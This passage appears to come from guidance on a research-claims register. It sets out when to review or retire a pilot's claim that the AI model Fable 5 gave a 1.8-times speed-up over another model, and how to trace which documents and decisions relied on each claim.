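| What would retire it | The repeat finds a speed-up below 1.2, with a confidence interval that excludes 1.8. Otherwise, the team reviews the entry by 31 May 2027. |

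The exact wording matters because the pilot compared two AI models, not AI with no AI, so "Fable 5 makes researchers 1.8 times as productive" would be a different and unsupported claim. Anyone who rewords the claim should also have to change the record and say what evidence supports the new version.

The review date should depend on how quickly the subject changes. Six months is reasonable here because the time horizons METR measures have been doubling about every four months, so newer models may soon make the comparison irrelevant to current work. A claim about how one fixed model represents years could stay relevant much longer, as long as researchers can still get the model.

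When the team retires an entry, it should keep the record and note whether a test refuted the claim or the claim went out of date. If the pilot's result holds up but nobody uses these two models any more, the result can still be a data point about 2026. If an outside test refutes the result, the team also needs to find everything it based on the claim. A list of the documents and decisions that used each claim would make this much easier. *Micropublications* proposes a format that would let software follow similar links between scientific papers.
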